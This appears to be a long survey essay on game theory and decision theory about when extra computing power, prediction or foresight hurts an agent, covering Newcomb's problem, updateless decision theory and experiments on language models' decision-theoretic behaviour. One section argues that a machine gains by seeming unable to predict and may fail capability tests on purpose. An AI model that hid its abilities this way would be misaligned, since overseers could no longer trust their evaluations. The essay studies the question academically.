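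Suppose player 2 has a quantum computer that factors easily, while player 1 has an ordinary computer that can't factor the number. In equilibrium, player 2 has to factor it, and player 1 gets 3. If player 1 is given a quantum computer too, that equilibrium still exists, but there are two new ones in which player 1 gets only 1. Seeman compares the worst equilibrium before and after, and on that basis player 1 should refuse the quantum computer.

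Player 1 might still get 3 in the first example, but Seeman's second example doesn't depend on choosing between equilibria. Player 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Player 2 plays A | Player 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays A** | 2, 1 | −2, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays B** | 3, 1 | −1, −1 |

Player 1 does better by playing B whatever player 2 does. Player 2 therefore plays A, and the payoffs are 3 for player 1 and 1 for player 2. Now suppose that player 1's payoffs from A rise by 2, perhaps because A involves a lot of computation and player 1 has bought a faster machine. Player 1 now gets either 4 or 0 from A, which is better than B in both columns. Player 2 expects this and switches to B, so player 1 gets 0. The game has only one equilibrium before the change and one after it, and player 1 is worse off by 3.

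Player 1 loses in these examples because a cost or an inability had ruled out the response that player 2 wanted, and the improvement makes that response attractive. Player 1 doesn't predict or learn anything. The improvement only hurts a player if the weakness had made that player stubborn. In Chicken, a driver who couldn't go straight would get 1, and would gain from overcoming the limitation.

### Zero-sum games

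Gilboa and Samet find that in a repeated zero-sum game, the stronger player has a strategy that holds any finite automaton, connected or not, to its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does. In Matching Pennies, an automaton that can't randomize can't guarantee itself a single win, because anyone who has learned how it works can predict its next move. It loses practically every round. The weaker player can still count on the stronger one to adapt, but in a zero-sum game the stronger player's best response is the one that hurts the weaker player most.

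Seeman proves a related result for a single round. If one player's payoffs improve in every outcome of a two-player constant-sum game (where the payoffs always add up to the same total), that player's equilibrium payoff can't fall, however the other player's payoffs change. But the guarantee can fail if both players have deductions from their payoffs for computation, even if the underlying game is constant-sum. In one of Seeman's examples, removing player 1's deduction reduces player 1's payoff from 2.5 to 2 and player 2's from 1 to 0.5. Neither player receives what the other loses through these deductions, so they have a shared interest in avoiding them.

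Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, analyze a game in which computing power helps the player who has it. Alice sends Bob a number, and he wins if he can factor it. Payoffs shrink with the time a player spends computing, so a player with a faster computer is in effect more patient. Under a natural assumption about how quickly the two players' payoffs shrink, Bob always wins if factoring is easy on average, and if it is hard, there are equilibria in which Alice does well. Alice gains nothing from knowing that Bob will factor her number if he can, because there is no number she can send that makes letting her win his best response.

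### What the argument depends on

Slepnev's game and repeated Chicken share three premises:

- The stronger player gives its best response to what the weaker one does.
- The weaker player knows this.
- The weaker player's choice doesn't depend on the stronger player's policy.

Suppose the machine in Slepnev's game writes 5 whatever it foresees, instead of giving its best response. If the human has already decided on 9, both get nothing, and the machine has given up a dollar. Refusing helps the machine only if the human expects it, in which case she should write 5. The machine could instead refuse unfair demands only some of the time, which would destroy fewer deals. The stronger player may also have no best response, as in Fortnow and Whang's example of the growing reward.

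Next, suppose the human isn't sure that the machine can predict her. She assigns probability $r$ to its being a predictor and expects it to write 5 if it isn't. If she writes 5, she gets 5 in both cases. If she writes 9, she gets 9 when the machine is a predictor and nothing when it isn't, so she averages $9r$. Numbers between 5 and 9 are worse than 9, because they get her less when the machine is a predictor and still get her nothing when it isn't. So she writes 9 if $r$ is above 5/9 and 5 if it is below.

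When $r$ is above 5/9, a predictor gets 1 and a machine that just writes 5 gets 0. Below 5/9, both get 5. As in Neyman's argument, the machine loses because of what the human believes, and the ability to predict never hurts it directly.

The premise that the weaker player's choice doesn't depend on the stronger player's policy is less obvious, but I think most of the disagreement about these games is over whether it holds.

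The machine that Soares and Fallenstein describe already uses policy selection, which means it chooses in advance how to respond to each possible observation and then sticks to that plan. A plan to refuse unfair demands can deter an opponent who foresees it. But the human in Slepnev's game never tries to foresee the machine's plan. She has only heard that the machine predicts well, so no plan would have changed what she wrote, and the machine's best plan is to answer 9 with 1.

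If she could read the machine's program, the machine could get 5 by always writing 5. It might also get 5 if many people played it in turn and heard how it had treated the others. The machine loses 1 when it refuses a demand of 9 but gains 4 each time a later player writes 5 instead of 9, so it could easily gain more from a few refusals than it lost. Refusing wouldn't work against Ben's automaton, which would go straight however many times it had crashed. Ann's refusals would help only if Ben expected them when he chose the automaton.

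### Using less power

A strong player can always use less of its power. For example, the machine could write 5 without simulating the human. Like a refusal, this helps only if she knows about it in time.

Holding back can also have side effects. In *Will AI Trade?*, Li and Deng (2025) study players who each commit at the start to an endless sequence of moves that eventually repeats. The length of the repeating block measures a player's computing power. Li and Deng first require each player to use a block of exactly its maximum length, and let both lengths grow while staying almost equal. If the lengths always differ slightly, the players can get as close as they like to a Nash equilibrium in every finite two-player game, but if the lengths are identical, they can't do so in some games.

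Matching Pennies, where the winner of each round gets 1 and the loser gets 0, shows why. Suppose one player repeats heads-tails and the other repeats heads-tails-tails. Over six rounds, each move in the first block is played against each move in the second exactly once, so neither player can line up its moves with the other's. If the blocks are the same length, each move faces the same opposing move in every repetition. At least one player then averages 1/2 or less, and that player could win every round by changing its block to counter the other's.

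Li and Deng then let players use shorter blocks than their maximum, and in Matching Pennies this makes a stable outcome impossible. If the player with the longer block (or either player, if the blocks are equally long) averages less than 2/3, it can switch to a block as long as its opponent's and win every round, gaining more than 1/3. If it averages at least 2/3, its opponent averages at most 1/3 and can gain at least 1/3 by reversing each of its own moves. So one of the players can always gain at least 1/3 by changing strategy, however powerful they are.

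Li and Deng interpret a stable outcome as no trade and an unstable one as trade, and suggest that AI agents able to limit their own computation could keep markets active. This seems like a stretch, since the players in the model trade nothing and never react to each other's moves. The result is more useful as a warning that having the option to use less power can change a game. The restraint also differs from the kind that the machine in Slepnev's game needs, because a player in Matching Pennies shortens its block to exploit its opponent's pattern and has no reason to want the opponent to know.

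In Zhu's (2025) *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, players choose prompts, and a fixed language model turns each prompt into probabilities over actions. One player's "mindset" is more expressive than another if its prompts can produce every behavior the other's can, and possibly more. Against an opponent whose behavior is fixed, a more expressive mindset can't hurt, for the same reason that free information can't hurt a lone decision-maker. Zhu notes that this need not hold in a two-player game, because the opponent may respond.

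Zhu gives reasons for this but no proof. The paper's worked example is rock-paper-scissors, a zero-sum game, where extra options can't lower the payoff a player can guarantee itself. Chicken is a better example. Suppose every prompt available to Ben makes his model go straight, and Ann knows this. She swerves, and he gets 4. If he gains a prompt that makes the model swerve, and Ann knows this too, the drivers may end up in the mixed equilibrium, where he gets 2.

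### When others will believe that a player is weak

In Slepnev's game, every machine does better if the human thinks it can't predict her. A predictor then gets 5 instead of 1, and a machine that always writes 5 gets 5 instead of nothing. Both would therefore claim that they can't predict her, and she would learn nothing from the claim.

Testing the machine wouldn't settle the matter either. Many correct predictions in a row would show that it can predict her, but a machine that fails may have failed on purpose. Seeman argues that people have similar reasons to appear less able than they are. In one example, two students share the credit for a ten-question assignment but can't exchange work before the deadline. If one of them finds the last three questions not worth the effort, the other does all ten, and the weaker student gets full credit without doing any work. A stronger student might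 therefore want to be mistaken for the weaker one. Seeman explains why people might signal inability by adapting an economic model in which job candidates use education to signal their ability.

The human also can't rely on a machine's promise not to predict her. If computation is free and unobserved, she should expect the machine to predict her whenever it can, just as Row expected Column to look up the state.

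Evidence about what the machine can do would be more convincing. The human might check that it has too little memory to simulate her, that it has to answer before it could finish the computation, or that it has no information about her. A small automaton with a published program would pass this check, because anyone could see that it had no hidden abilities. For a more general machine, she would also need to know that it couldn't get help from another computer or replace its program before the game began.

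## Predicting a predictor: should an agent act on everything it can work out?

The machine in the demand game got only $1 because it worked out the human's choice and then gave its best response. Perhaps the fault lay in its decision rule, the procedure that turns what it knows into a choice. Philosophers and AI researchers have mostly argued about this using Newcomb's problem, a puzzle named after the physicist William Newcomb and published by the philosopher Robert Nozick in 1969.

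### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. It can take either the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already forecast its choice. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it put the million in the opaque box, and otherwise it left that box empty. The predictor is usually right, and the agent knows all of this.

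| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent one-boxes** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent two-boxes** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more in both columns, but the agent's choice is evidence about which column it is in. If the predictor is right with probability $p$, one-boxers average $1,000,000p$ dollars and two-boxers average $1,000 + 1,000,000(1-p)$. One-boxers do better whenever $p$ is above 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, they average $900,000, while two-boxers average $101,000. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) describes this as a conflict between the principles of dominance and maximizing expected utility.

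Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an action by the average outcome given that the agent takes it, so it recommends one-boxing. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the action causes. Soares and Fallenstein describe a standard way to formalize CDT, which is to draw a graph of what causes what, cut the links leading into the agent's action, set the action by hand, and see what changes. The forecast came before the action, so it stays the same, and CDT recommends two-boxing.

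The two theories also give different answers in a prisoner's dilemma between copies. Suppose Bill and Rose run the same deterministic program, with the same payoffs for their caps as before. For any fixed choice by the other player, keeping a cap is still better by 1, so if they follow CDT, both keep their caps and each gets 1. If they follow EDT, they take into account that their choices will match, so they compare 2 with 1 and both hand over their caps. If the players make the same choice only 90% of the time, a player who hands over still averages 1.8, while one who keeps averages 1.2. Handing over has the higher average as long as the choices match more than 75% of the time.

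EDT can also go wrong, because it counts correlations that have nothing to do with what an action would achieve. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take a poor action, and will take the best one only if cosmic rays have damaged it. Taking the best action is then evidence of damage, so EDT may rate it below the poor one.

### An agent that can simulate the predictor

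In a variant of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", the agent has more computing power than the predictor. (A commenter in the online discussion *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* credits it to the writer Gary Drescher.) The payoffs are the same, and the reasoning goes as follows:

1. The agent can run an exact simulation of the predictor, so it can find out what the opaque box contains before choosing.
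2. If the box is full, two-boxing gets it $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the box is empty, two-boxing gets it $1,000 instead of nothing. So it will two-box either way.
3. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it can follow this argument in the abstract. It expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty.
4. The agent runs the simulation, learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

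A weaker agent that couldn't run the simulation would get $1,000,000 if the predictor expected it to one-box. The extra computing power would then cost the stronger agent $999,000.

This loss affects an EDT agent but not a CDT agent. A CDT agent two-boxes whether or not it can simulate the predictor, so it gets $1,000 in both cases. An EDT agent one-boxes as long as it doesn't know what the box contains. Once it learns the contents by simulating the predictor, its choice is no longer evidence about them, so it two-boxes.

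### Is the decision rule at fault?

The argument that "agent simulates predictor" reveals a fault in the agent's rule has four premises:

- The payoff depends only on what the agent chooses and what the predictor expects it to choose.
- The predictor would have filled the box for an equally powerful agent whose rule was to one-box even after running the simulation.
- The agent could have followed that rule.
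- One decision rule is better than another if agents that follow it do better.

If all four are true, a rule of always giving the best response to everything the agent can work out is worse than a rule that sometimes passes up $1,000.

Defenders of two-boxing usually deny that getting better results makes a rule better. In his 1981 paper *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis argued that two-boxers end up poor because they never had the chance to take a million. By the time they chose, he argued, the box was empty because the predictor had reserved the money for people who choose irrationally.

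In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz agrees that two-boxing is rational, even when both boxes are transparent. He is criticizing a theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which an agent asks what would happen if its decision procedure gave one answer rather than another. Its defenders say that agents following it do better than CDT agents, but Schwarz thinks this depends on how one measures success. When a one-boxer and a two-boxer face boxes with the same contents, the two-boxer always gets $1,000 more. The one-boxer does better only if the measure also counts how an agent's dispositions affect which boxes it faces.

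Schwarz accepts that it makes sense to count such effects, and treats this as a question for an engineer deciding which rule to build into an agent. The best rule would still depend on the environment, because somebody might want to punish agents that follow functional decision theory. An agent that follows CDT will also cooperate with its twin if it cares about the twin's payoff as much as its own. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations almost never arise in a world like ours.

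Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, think Newcomblike situations are common when AI systems deal with people or other agents. A self-driving car may learn to drive carefully while other road users know nothing about it. Once those road users learn that cars of this type avoid risks, they may cut the cars off more often, and drivers have reportedly already bullied timid self-driving cars. The outcome then depends on both the car's policy and its action at that moment. If other agents can study an AI system, the engineer's question seems more useful. Schwarz himself allows that purely selfish agents might do better over their lifetimes by following functional decision theory.

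Another objection is that the problem is unfair. No decision rule can do well on every problem, because somebody could punish every agent that doesn't follow one particular rule, such as choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet. Defenders of one-boxing reply that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what an agent chooses, not to how it reaches the choice. The opening post of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* accepts this for Newcomb's problem but doubts that it covers the variant, where the predictor can reliably forecast only agents below some level of complexity. In reply, one commenter imagines a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. It would eventually expect one-boxing from any agent that always one-boxed, whatever the agent's program. One participant accepts that dealing with other agents can be unfair. Another doubts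 that it is useful to define a class of fair problems, and suggests looking for the rule that makes the best trade-offs on the problems an agent will meet.

The objection succeeds if the predictor can tell which powerful agents would still one-box, because the agent's rule then costs it the million. If the predictor instead assumes that every agent able to simulate it will two-box, no rule would have earned the million, and the agent might as well take the $1,000. The machine was in this position when it faced a human who had only heard that the machine predicted well. A commenter in the same discussion says that the 2011 source cited for the game against the human doesn't contain it, and believes they were the first to propose it as a hard case for this kind of theory.

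The agent could also decline to run the simulation. An EDT agent would want to decline, because before it knows the contents it expects $1,000 if it runs the simulation and $1,000,000 if it doesn't. This works only if the predictor can foresee that the agent will decline. The agent might also need the simulation for something else, or work out the contents by accident while thinking about another problem. A plan to one-box regardless of what it learns would avoid both difficulties.

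### Choosing a policy before looking

Policy selection produces plans of this kind. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing it full. An agent that chooses after looking would take both, so it finds the large box empty and gets $1,000. An agent that chooses a complete plan in advance can compare what each plan earns. If the predictor is accurate, every plan that includes taking only the large box when it is full earns $1,000,000, and the others earn at most $1,000.

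Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent loses nothing by choosing this way. If the best plan is to respond optimally to each observation, the agent can adopt that plan. An agent that decides only after observing can't always follow the best plan, because it can't make itself leave the $1,000.

This argument assumes that the agent compares plans correctly, which a CDT agent may not do. Soares and Fallenstein describe a CDT agent that is about to face a copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma and can rewrite its own program. If it can do this before it is copied, it will make itself a cooperator, because the change will cause both copies to cooperate and it will get 2 instead of 1. If it can do this only afterwards, it will leave its program alone, because changing one copy has no effect on the other. So a CDT agent that selects policies does well only against predictions based on the program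 it has after choosing its policy, and in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem the prediction has already been made.

A possible solution is for the agent to consider what would follow if its algorithm gave a different output everywhere it runs, including in a copy or a predictor's simulation. A program that considers defecting then has to imagine that its copy defects too. Philosophers call these suppositions logical counterfactuals, because a computation's output is a matter of logic. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer scientist Wei Dai proposed in 2009, combines this idea with policy selection.

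Nobody has found a satisfactory way to make logical counterfactuals precise. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an agent would have to recognize its own algorithm when it is written in an unfamiliar programming language or in deliberately obscure code. It would also need to know how its choice bears on programs that only partly resemble it, such as an opponent that does the same thing 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise.

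### Searching for proofs

One version of UDT uses mathematical proof, so the agent doesn't need a list of its copies. The agent has a description of its environment and of its own program. It considers the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome, it goes through every available policy and looks for a formal proof that the outcome follows if its program outputs that policy. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof.

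In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that runs a perfect copy of the agent, the agent first looks for a proof that some action leads to $1,001,000. It finds none, because the opaque box is always empty for an agent that takes both boxes. It then finds a proof that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, so it one-boxes. No real computer could always tell whether such a proof exists, but Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want to define the best policy, not write a practical program.

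A more serious problem is that anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose that High, Medium and Low are worth 3, 2 and 1, and that the search evaluates a program that always outputs Low. One can prove that this program doesn't output Medium and therefore, in standard logic, that if it outputs Medium, it gets 3, because an if-then statement with a false first half counts as true. The search may therefore pick Medium as the best policy. This can't happen when the search evaluates its own program, because a proof that it won't choose a policy could lead it to choose that policy, which is impossible if the axioms are consistent. Schwarz makes a similar objection to functional decision theory. By the usual standards of mathematics, if the theory in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that the opaque box contains a million, and also that it contains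 a round square.

The method also fails in "agent simulates predictor". Abram Demski explains in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) that the formal version gives the agent more computing power but the predictor stronger axioms, which let it prove more. The agent proves what the box contains by simulating the predictor. It can't prove that the forecast will be correct, because it would have to trust axioms stronger than its own. It therefore proves what two-boxing will pay but finds no proof that one-boxing leads to a million, so it two-boxes, as the predictor has already proved it would.

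The agent succeeds if it instead has stronger axioms and less computing power than the predictor. It can then prove that the forecast will match its choice, but it can't work out the forecast beforehand. It finds a proof that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and no proof that two-boxing pays $1,001,000.

### Ignoring a fact one has deduced

The idea of an agent ignoring something it has seen is fairly clear. The agent can choose its policy using the probabilities it assigned to each possible observation before it looked.

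This is harder for a fact that the agent has deduced. Ordinary probability theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1 from the start. If the contents of the box follow from the predictor's program, an ideal reasoner that knows the program was never uncertain about them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes such a reasoner, Alexei, who can hold an entire video game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he knows how each possible game would respond to any input. Real agents start out unsure of such things, but they reduce their uncertainty by reasoning, and they need to reason to choose a policy. So an agent must think long enough to see that one-boxers tend to find full boxes, but stop before it works out whether its own box is full.

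Demski proposes that the agent choose its policy early in its thinking. He uses a logical inductor, a procedure that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. It works like a market in which traders bet on which statements are true. The agent could run for $n$ steps, but it chooses its policy after far fewer, such as $\log n$. The policy then determines how the agent uses everything it works out later.

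In "agent simulates predictor", suppose the predictor has less time than the agent but enough to reproduce this early stage and see which policy the agent has chosen. At that stage the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, but it can tell that predictable one-boxers get the million, so it chooses to one-box. If the predictor fills the box whenever it is at least 95% confident of one-boxing, the agent can do slightly better by one-boxing with a probability just above 95%.

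It is harder to say how early the agent should choose its policy. Suppose a predictor looks up a distant digit of π. If the digit is odd, it asks the agent for $100. If the digit is even, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid when asked. An agent that can't yet compute the digit, and thinks odd and even equally likely, expects to gain 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 from a policy of paying. An agent that already knows the digit is odd expects only to lose $100 by paying. Choosing earlier lets the agent commit to paying even when the digit is easy to compute, but it also makes the agent rely on cruder beliefs about everything else.

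Demski calls his method a "dirty hack" and offers no principle for when to choose. Martín Soto argues in a comment on the post that no general solution is possible, because an agent would already have to know which facts to ignore to stop at the right point, unless it happened to start with the right beliefs.

Demski also thinks the method fails on a problem called Troll Bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge safely and 5 for staying put. But it sometimes acts at random to learn, and if it crosses during such an experiment, a troll blows up the bridge and it gets 0. In his proof sketch, the agent eventually convinces itself that crossing always leads to 0, and stops crossing except in experiments. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this. In another comment, the AI researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the proof works.

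### How trained systems behave

Bell and colleagues studied value-based reinforcement learning, in which a system estimates the reward from each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box contains 10 or nothing and the transparent box contains 5. The predictor knows the probability $x$ that the system takes only the opaque box, and puts the 10 in it with probability $x$.

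For any given $x$, one-boxing earns $10x$ on average and two-boxing earns $10x + 5$. The system learns that two-boxing pays 5 more and does it more often. But its overall average is

$$x \cdot 10x + (1-x)(10x + 5) = 5 + 5x,$$

which falls from 10 to 5 as $x$ goes from 1 to 0. The system learns its way to the worst possible policy.

Bell and colleagues proved that if such a system settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be "ratifiable", meaning that it uses only actions that are best given the policy itself. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy here. A system that stops trying both actions could still get stuck on one-boxing, because it would never learn that two-boxing gives a higher reward. The result also depends on the predictor forecasting probabilities. In most versions of the problem, the predictor instead forecasts the actual choice with a fixed accuracy.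 The problem is then an ordinary learning task, and one-boxing has the higher average reward if the predictor is accurate enough.

When a system plays a game against a copy of itself, a policy is ratifiable if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium for both copies to follow it. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such policy is to defect. A 2026 research note, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, found that a different kind of reinforcement learning had a similar effect on Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In the note's version of the dilemma, each player got 1 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector got 2 and a lone cooperator lost 1.

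For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 answers and scored each by its average payoff against the others. They then reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. Suppose 8 answers cooperate and 8 defect. A cooperating answer faces 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages about −0.07, while a defecting answer faces 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages about 1.07. So training favors defection, even though every answer would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected. Like CDT, this scoring compares actions while holding the other copies' choices fixed.

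The training also changed Kimi's views in abstract discussion. Over 1,000 samples, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. Before training, it never agreed that cooperating with a twin is irrational, but afterwards it agreed in 18 of 20 samples. On 24 of the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a decision theory benchmark, Kimi's answer moved from one that only EDT supports to one that only CDT supports, while 2 answers moved the other way. The researchers chose a very simple setting to make the effect easy to produce. They don't know how large it would be in ordinary training or how easily developers could reverse it.

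DTBench also includes 407 questions with objectively correct answers, on accurate predictions of a model's own behavior and dealings with near-copies. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 gets 98% of them right. Random guessing would score 40%, according to the research group Epoch AI. More capable models also tend to favor EDT more. When the researchers who trained Kimi asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol which theory they preferred, each named functional decision theory in all 100 samples.

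These attitudes don't show what such models would do after simulating a predictor, because EDT and updateless theories agree on most of the attitude questions. Cooper counted 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully give the EDT answer, and only 2 of these separated ordinary EDT from its updateless version. In "agent simulates predictor", the difference between those two versions is worth $999,000 to the agent.

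In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled each decision ten times. Six of the models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of samples, and never at 100%.

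In their written reasoning, the models mostly appealed to their own payoff. With higher scores, they more often argued that similar players would reach the same decision. Many treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, and then had to guess what it would do the rest of the time. With the payoffs for the caps, a player should cooperate at scores above 50% if it assumes the other will defect the rest of the time, or above 75% if it assumes the other will make the opposite choice.

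Za, Panos and Čuhel, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, also found that cooperation depended on expected similarity in behavior. The seven models they studied cooperated as much with a stranger as with a copy of themselves when the other's choices would match theirs.

This kind of reasoning works only if the choices are linked. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Chan argues in *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) that cooperation between different models without communication may require quite advanced abilities beyond a willingness to reason this way. A model that just expects others to think as it does may cooperate with one that defects, and Chan sees some evidence that GPT-5 is vulnerable to this. With the payoffs for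 the caps, the cooperating model would then get 0, while a model that always defected would get at least 1.

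## Foresight: how looking further ahead can end cooperation

Players whose choices aren't linked can still cooperate if they meet repeatedly, because each can respond tomorrow to what the other does today. This can break down when both foresee the last day. Suppose Bill and Rose choose whether to hand over their caps once a day for exactly ten days, with the same payoffs as before: 2 each if both hand over their caps, 1 each if both keep them, and 3 and 0 if only one keeps. On day 10, neither can respond later to what the other does, so both keep. On day 9, both know that they will keep on day 10 whatever happens now, so handing over a cap brings no later benefit, and both keep again. The same reasoning applies to day 8, and so on back to day 1.

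This is backward induction, which means solving a game by working out the last move first and reasoning back to the start. It leaves Bill and Rose with 10 each, half what they would have had by swapping every day.

Now suppose each hands over a cap as long as the other has done so, but starts keeping it once they notice the end is near. If both notice with $k$ days left, each gets $2(10-k) + k = 20 - k$, so each extra day of shared foresight lowers both totals by 1. But if Bill notices one day earlier than Rose, he keeps his cap on a day when she still hands hers over, so he gets $21 - k$ and she gets $18 - k$. However far ahead Rose looks, Bill does best by looking exactly one day further, and the same is true for her. If both can secretly extend their foresight, they end up back at 10 each.

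A far-sighted player doesn't have this problem when the other player is short-sighted. If Bill can reason through all ten days and knows that Rose will notice the end only on day 10, his best plan is to hand over his cap for eight days and keep it for the last two. He gets 20 and she gets 17, whereas both would get 19 if he were as short-sighted as she is. Keeping his cap from day 1 would earn him only 12, because she would stop handing hers over.

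### The centipede game

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced another standard example in 1981. In a centipede game, two players take turns to either take the larger share of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, used a version with six decision points, or nodes:

| Node | Who chooses | A's payoff if the chooser takes | B's payoff if the chooser takes |
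|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

If B passes at node 6, both get nothing, so B will take there. A can foresee this, so at node 5 it compares 150 with 60 and takes. At node 4, B compares 120 with 50 and takes. The same reasoning applies at every earlier node, so A takes at node 1 and the players get 30 and 10. If both had passed until A took at node 5, each would have got five times as much.

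Here too, foresight helps a player when the other player lacks it. If A knows that B will pass at nodes 2 and 4, A can wait until node 5 and collect 150.

### When others can see how far a player looks

In these examples, the short-sighted player gains nothing from being short-sighted, but such a player can benefit if others can tell. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) studies a prisoner's dilemma of uncertain length in which players first choose how many rounds in advance they will learn that the game is ending. Each then has a probability $p$ of seeing the other's choice.

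Suppose the payoffs in each round are 4 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 if only one defects. A short-sighted player learns about the end with one round left and defects only then. A far-sighted player learns with three rounds left. It defects in the last two, and also in the one before if it can see that its opponent is far-sighted too. Everyone cooperates until the last three rounds, so only those matter. If $p$ is 2/3, a player's average total over them is as follows:

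| | Against a short-sighted player | Against a far-sighted player |
|---|---|---|
| **Short-sighted player** | 9 | 5 |
| **Far-sighted player** | 10 | 4 |

The payoffs are in the same order as in Chicken, with foresight corresponding to going straight. Looking further ahead earns a higher payoff against a short-sighted opponent, but being short-sighted earns more against a far-sighted one, because far-sighted players defect earlier when they recognize each other. If the population is split evenly between the two kinds, both average 7.

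Heller proves that a mixture like this is stable, meaning that a few newcomers with different foresight or a different strategy would not take over. The result requires $p$ to be neither too low nor too high. Short-sightedness can work as a commitment device only if others notice it, so when foresight is hard to see, short-sighted players benefit too little from their limitation. When foresight is nearly always visible, the players get caught in an arms race towards longer foresight and earlier defection.

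### Too little memory to count the days

Limits on memory can restore cooperation even when everyone knows the number of rounds. Suppose Bill and Rose must each use an automaton like those in Gilboa and Samet's game. If its partner always cooperates, an automaton needs ten different states to hand over its cap for nine days and keep it on the tenth. If it returned to an earlier state before the tenth day, it would repeat the same moves from then on and never keep its cap. So an automaton with nine states or fewer can't wait until the last day to defect.

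That is enough to make full cooperation an equilibrium. Suppose Rose plays tit-for-tat, handing over her cap on day 1 and then copying what Bill did the day before. Each time Bill keeps his cap, he gains 1 that day and loses 2 the next, except on day 10, when there is no next day. Bill can get more than 20 only by keeping his cap on day 10 and on no other day. If neither player can have more than nine states, both can play tit-for-tat and get 20, and neither can gain by changing strategy.

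Neyman's 1985 paper, *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, shows that the limit can be much looser than this. According to Neyman's restatement of the theorem in *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, the number of states can be as large as any fixed power of the number of rounds. For example, in a long enough game of $T$ rounds, if both players have $T^3$ states, some equilibrium gives them almost the full payoff from cooperation.

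Automata of that size could easily count to $T$. Halpern and Pass (2014) write in *Algorithmic Rationality* that they can't do so in equilibrium because they must use many of their states to remember a short stretch of play in which both players moved at random. Halpern and Pass think such complicated strategies are a poor explanation of why people cooperate.

The survey also reports that nearly full cooperation remains an equilibrium if only the weaker player's memory is limited, provided that the limit grows with the length of the game but more slowly than exponentially. If both players have a number of states that grows exponentially at a fast enough rate, they can run any strategy. The original equilibria then return, and in the prisoner's dilemma both players defect in every round.

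### Memory that costs something

Halpern and Pass instead let players run any program but reduce their payoffs for using memory. Each player sees the other's last move before choosing, so tit-for-tat needs no memory, whereas defecting only in the last round requires tracking the round number. In their version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and −3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets −5. They discount later rounds by multiplying the payoff from round $m$ by $\delta^m$, where $\delta$ is between 0.5 and 1.

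Defecting only in the last of $N$ rounds gains a player $2\delta^N$. If the memory this requires reduces the player's payoff by at least that much, there is no net gain. Defecting earlier gains 2 in that round but loses at least 6 in the next, before discounting. So both players can play tit-for-tat in equilibrium. If $\delta$ is 0.9, the reduction has to be at least about 0.70 in a ten-round game, but only about 0.00005 in a 100-round game.

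If using memory reduces only one player's payoff, that player still uses tit-for-tat. The other cooperates until the last round and then defects, gaining 2 in that round while its partner loses 8. Both players cooperate in every earlier round. Halpern and Pass suggest testing whether keeping count is a burden for people by showing them how many rounds are left. A change in their behavior would be a sign that it is.

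### Players who forecast only a few moves ahead

*Learning Limited Forecast Equilibria* (Jehiel, 1998) describes a model in which two players take turns to move. They have no trouble with memory, but each forecasts only a fixed number of moves ahead and picks the action with the best average payoff over that stretch. In a limited forecast equilibrium, the forecasts are correct, including forecasts of what would follow a move that nobody makes.

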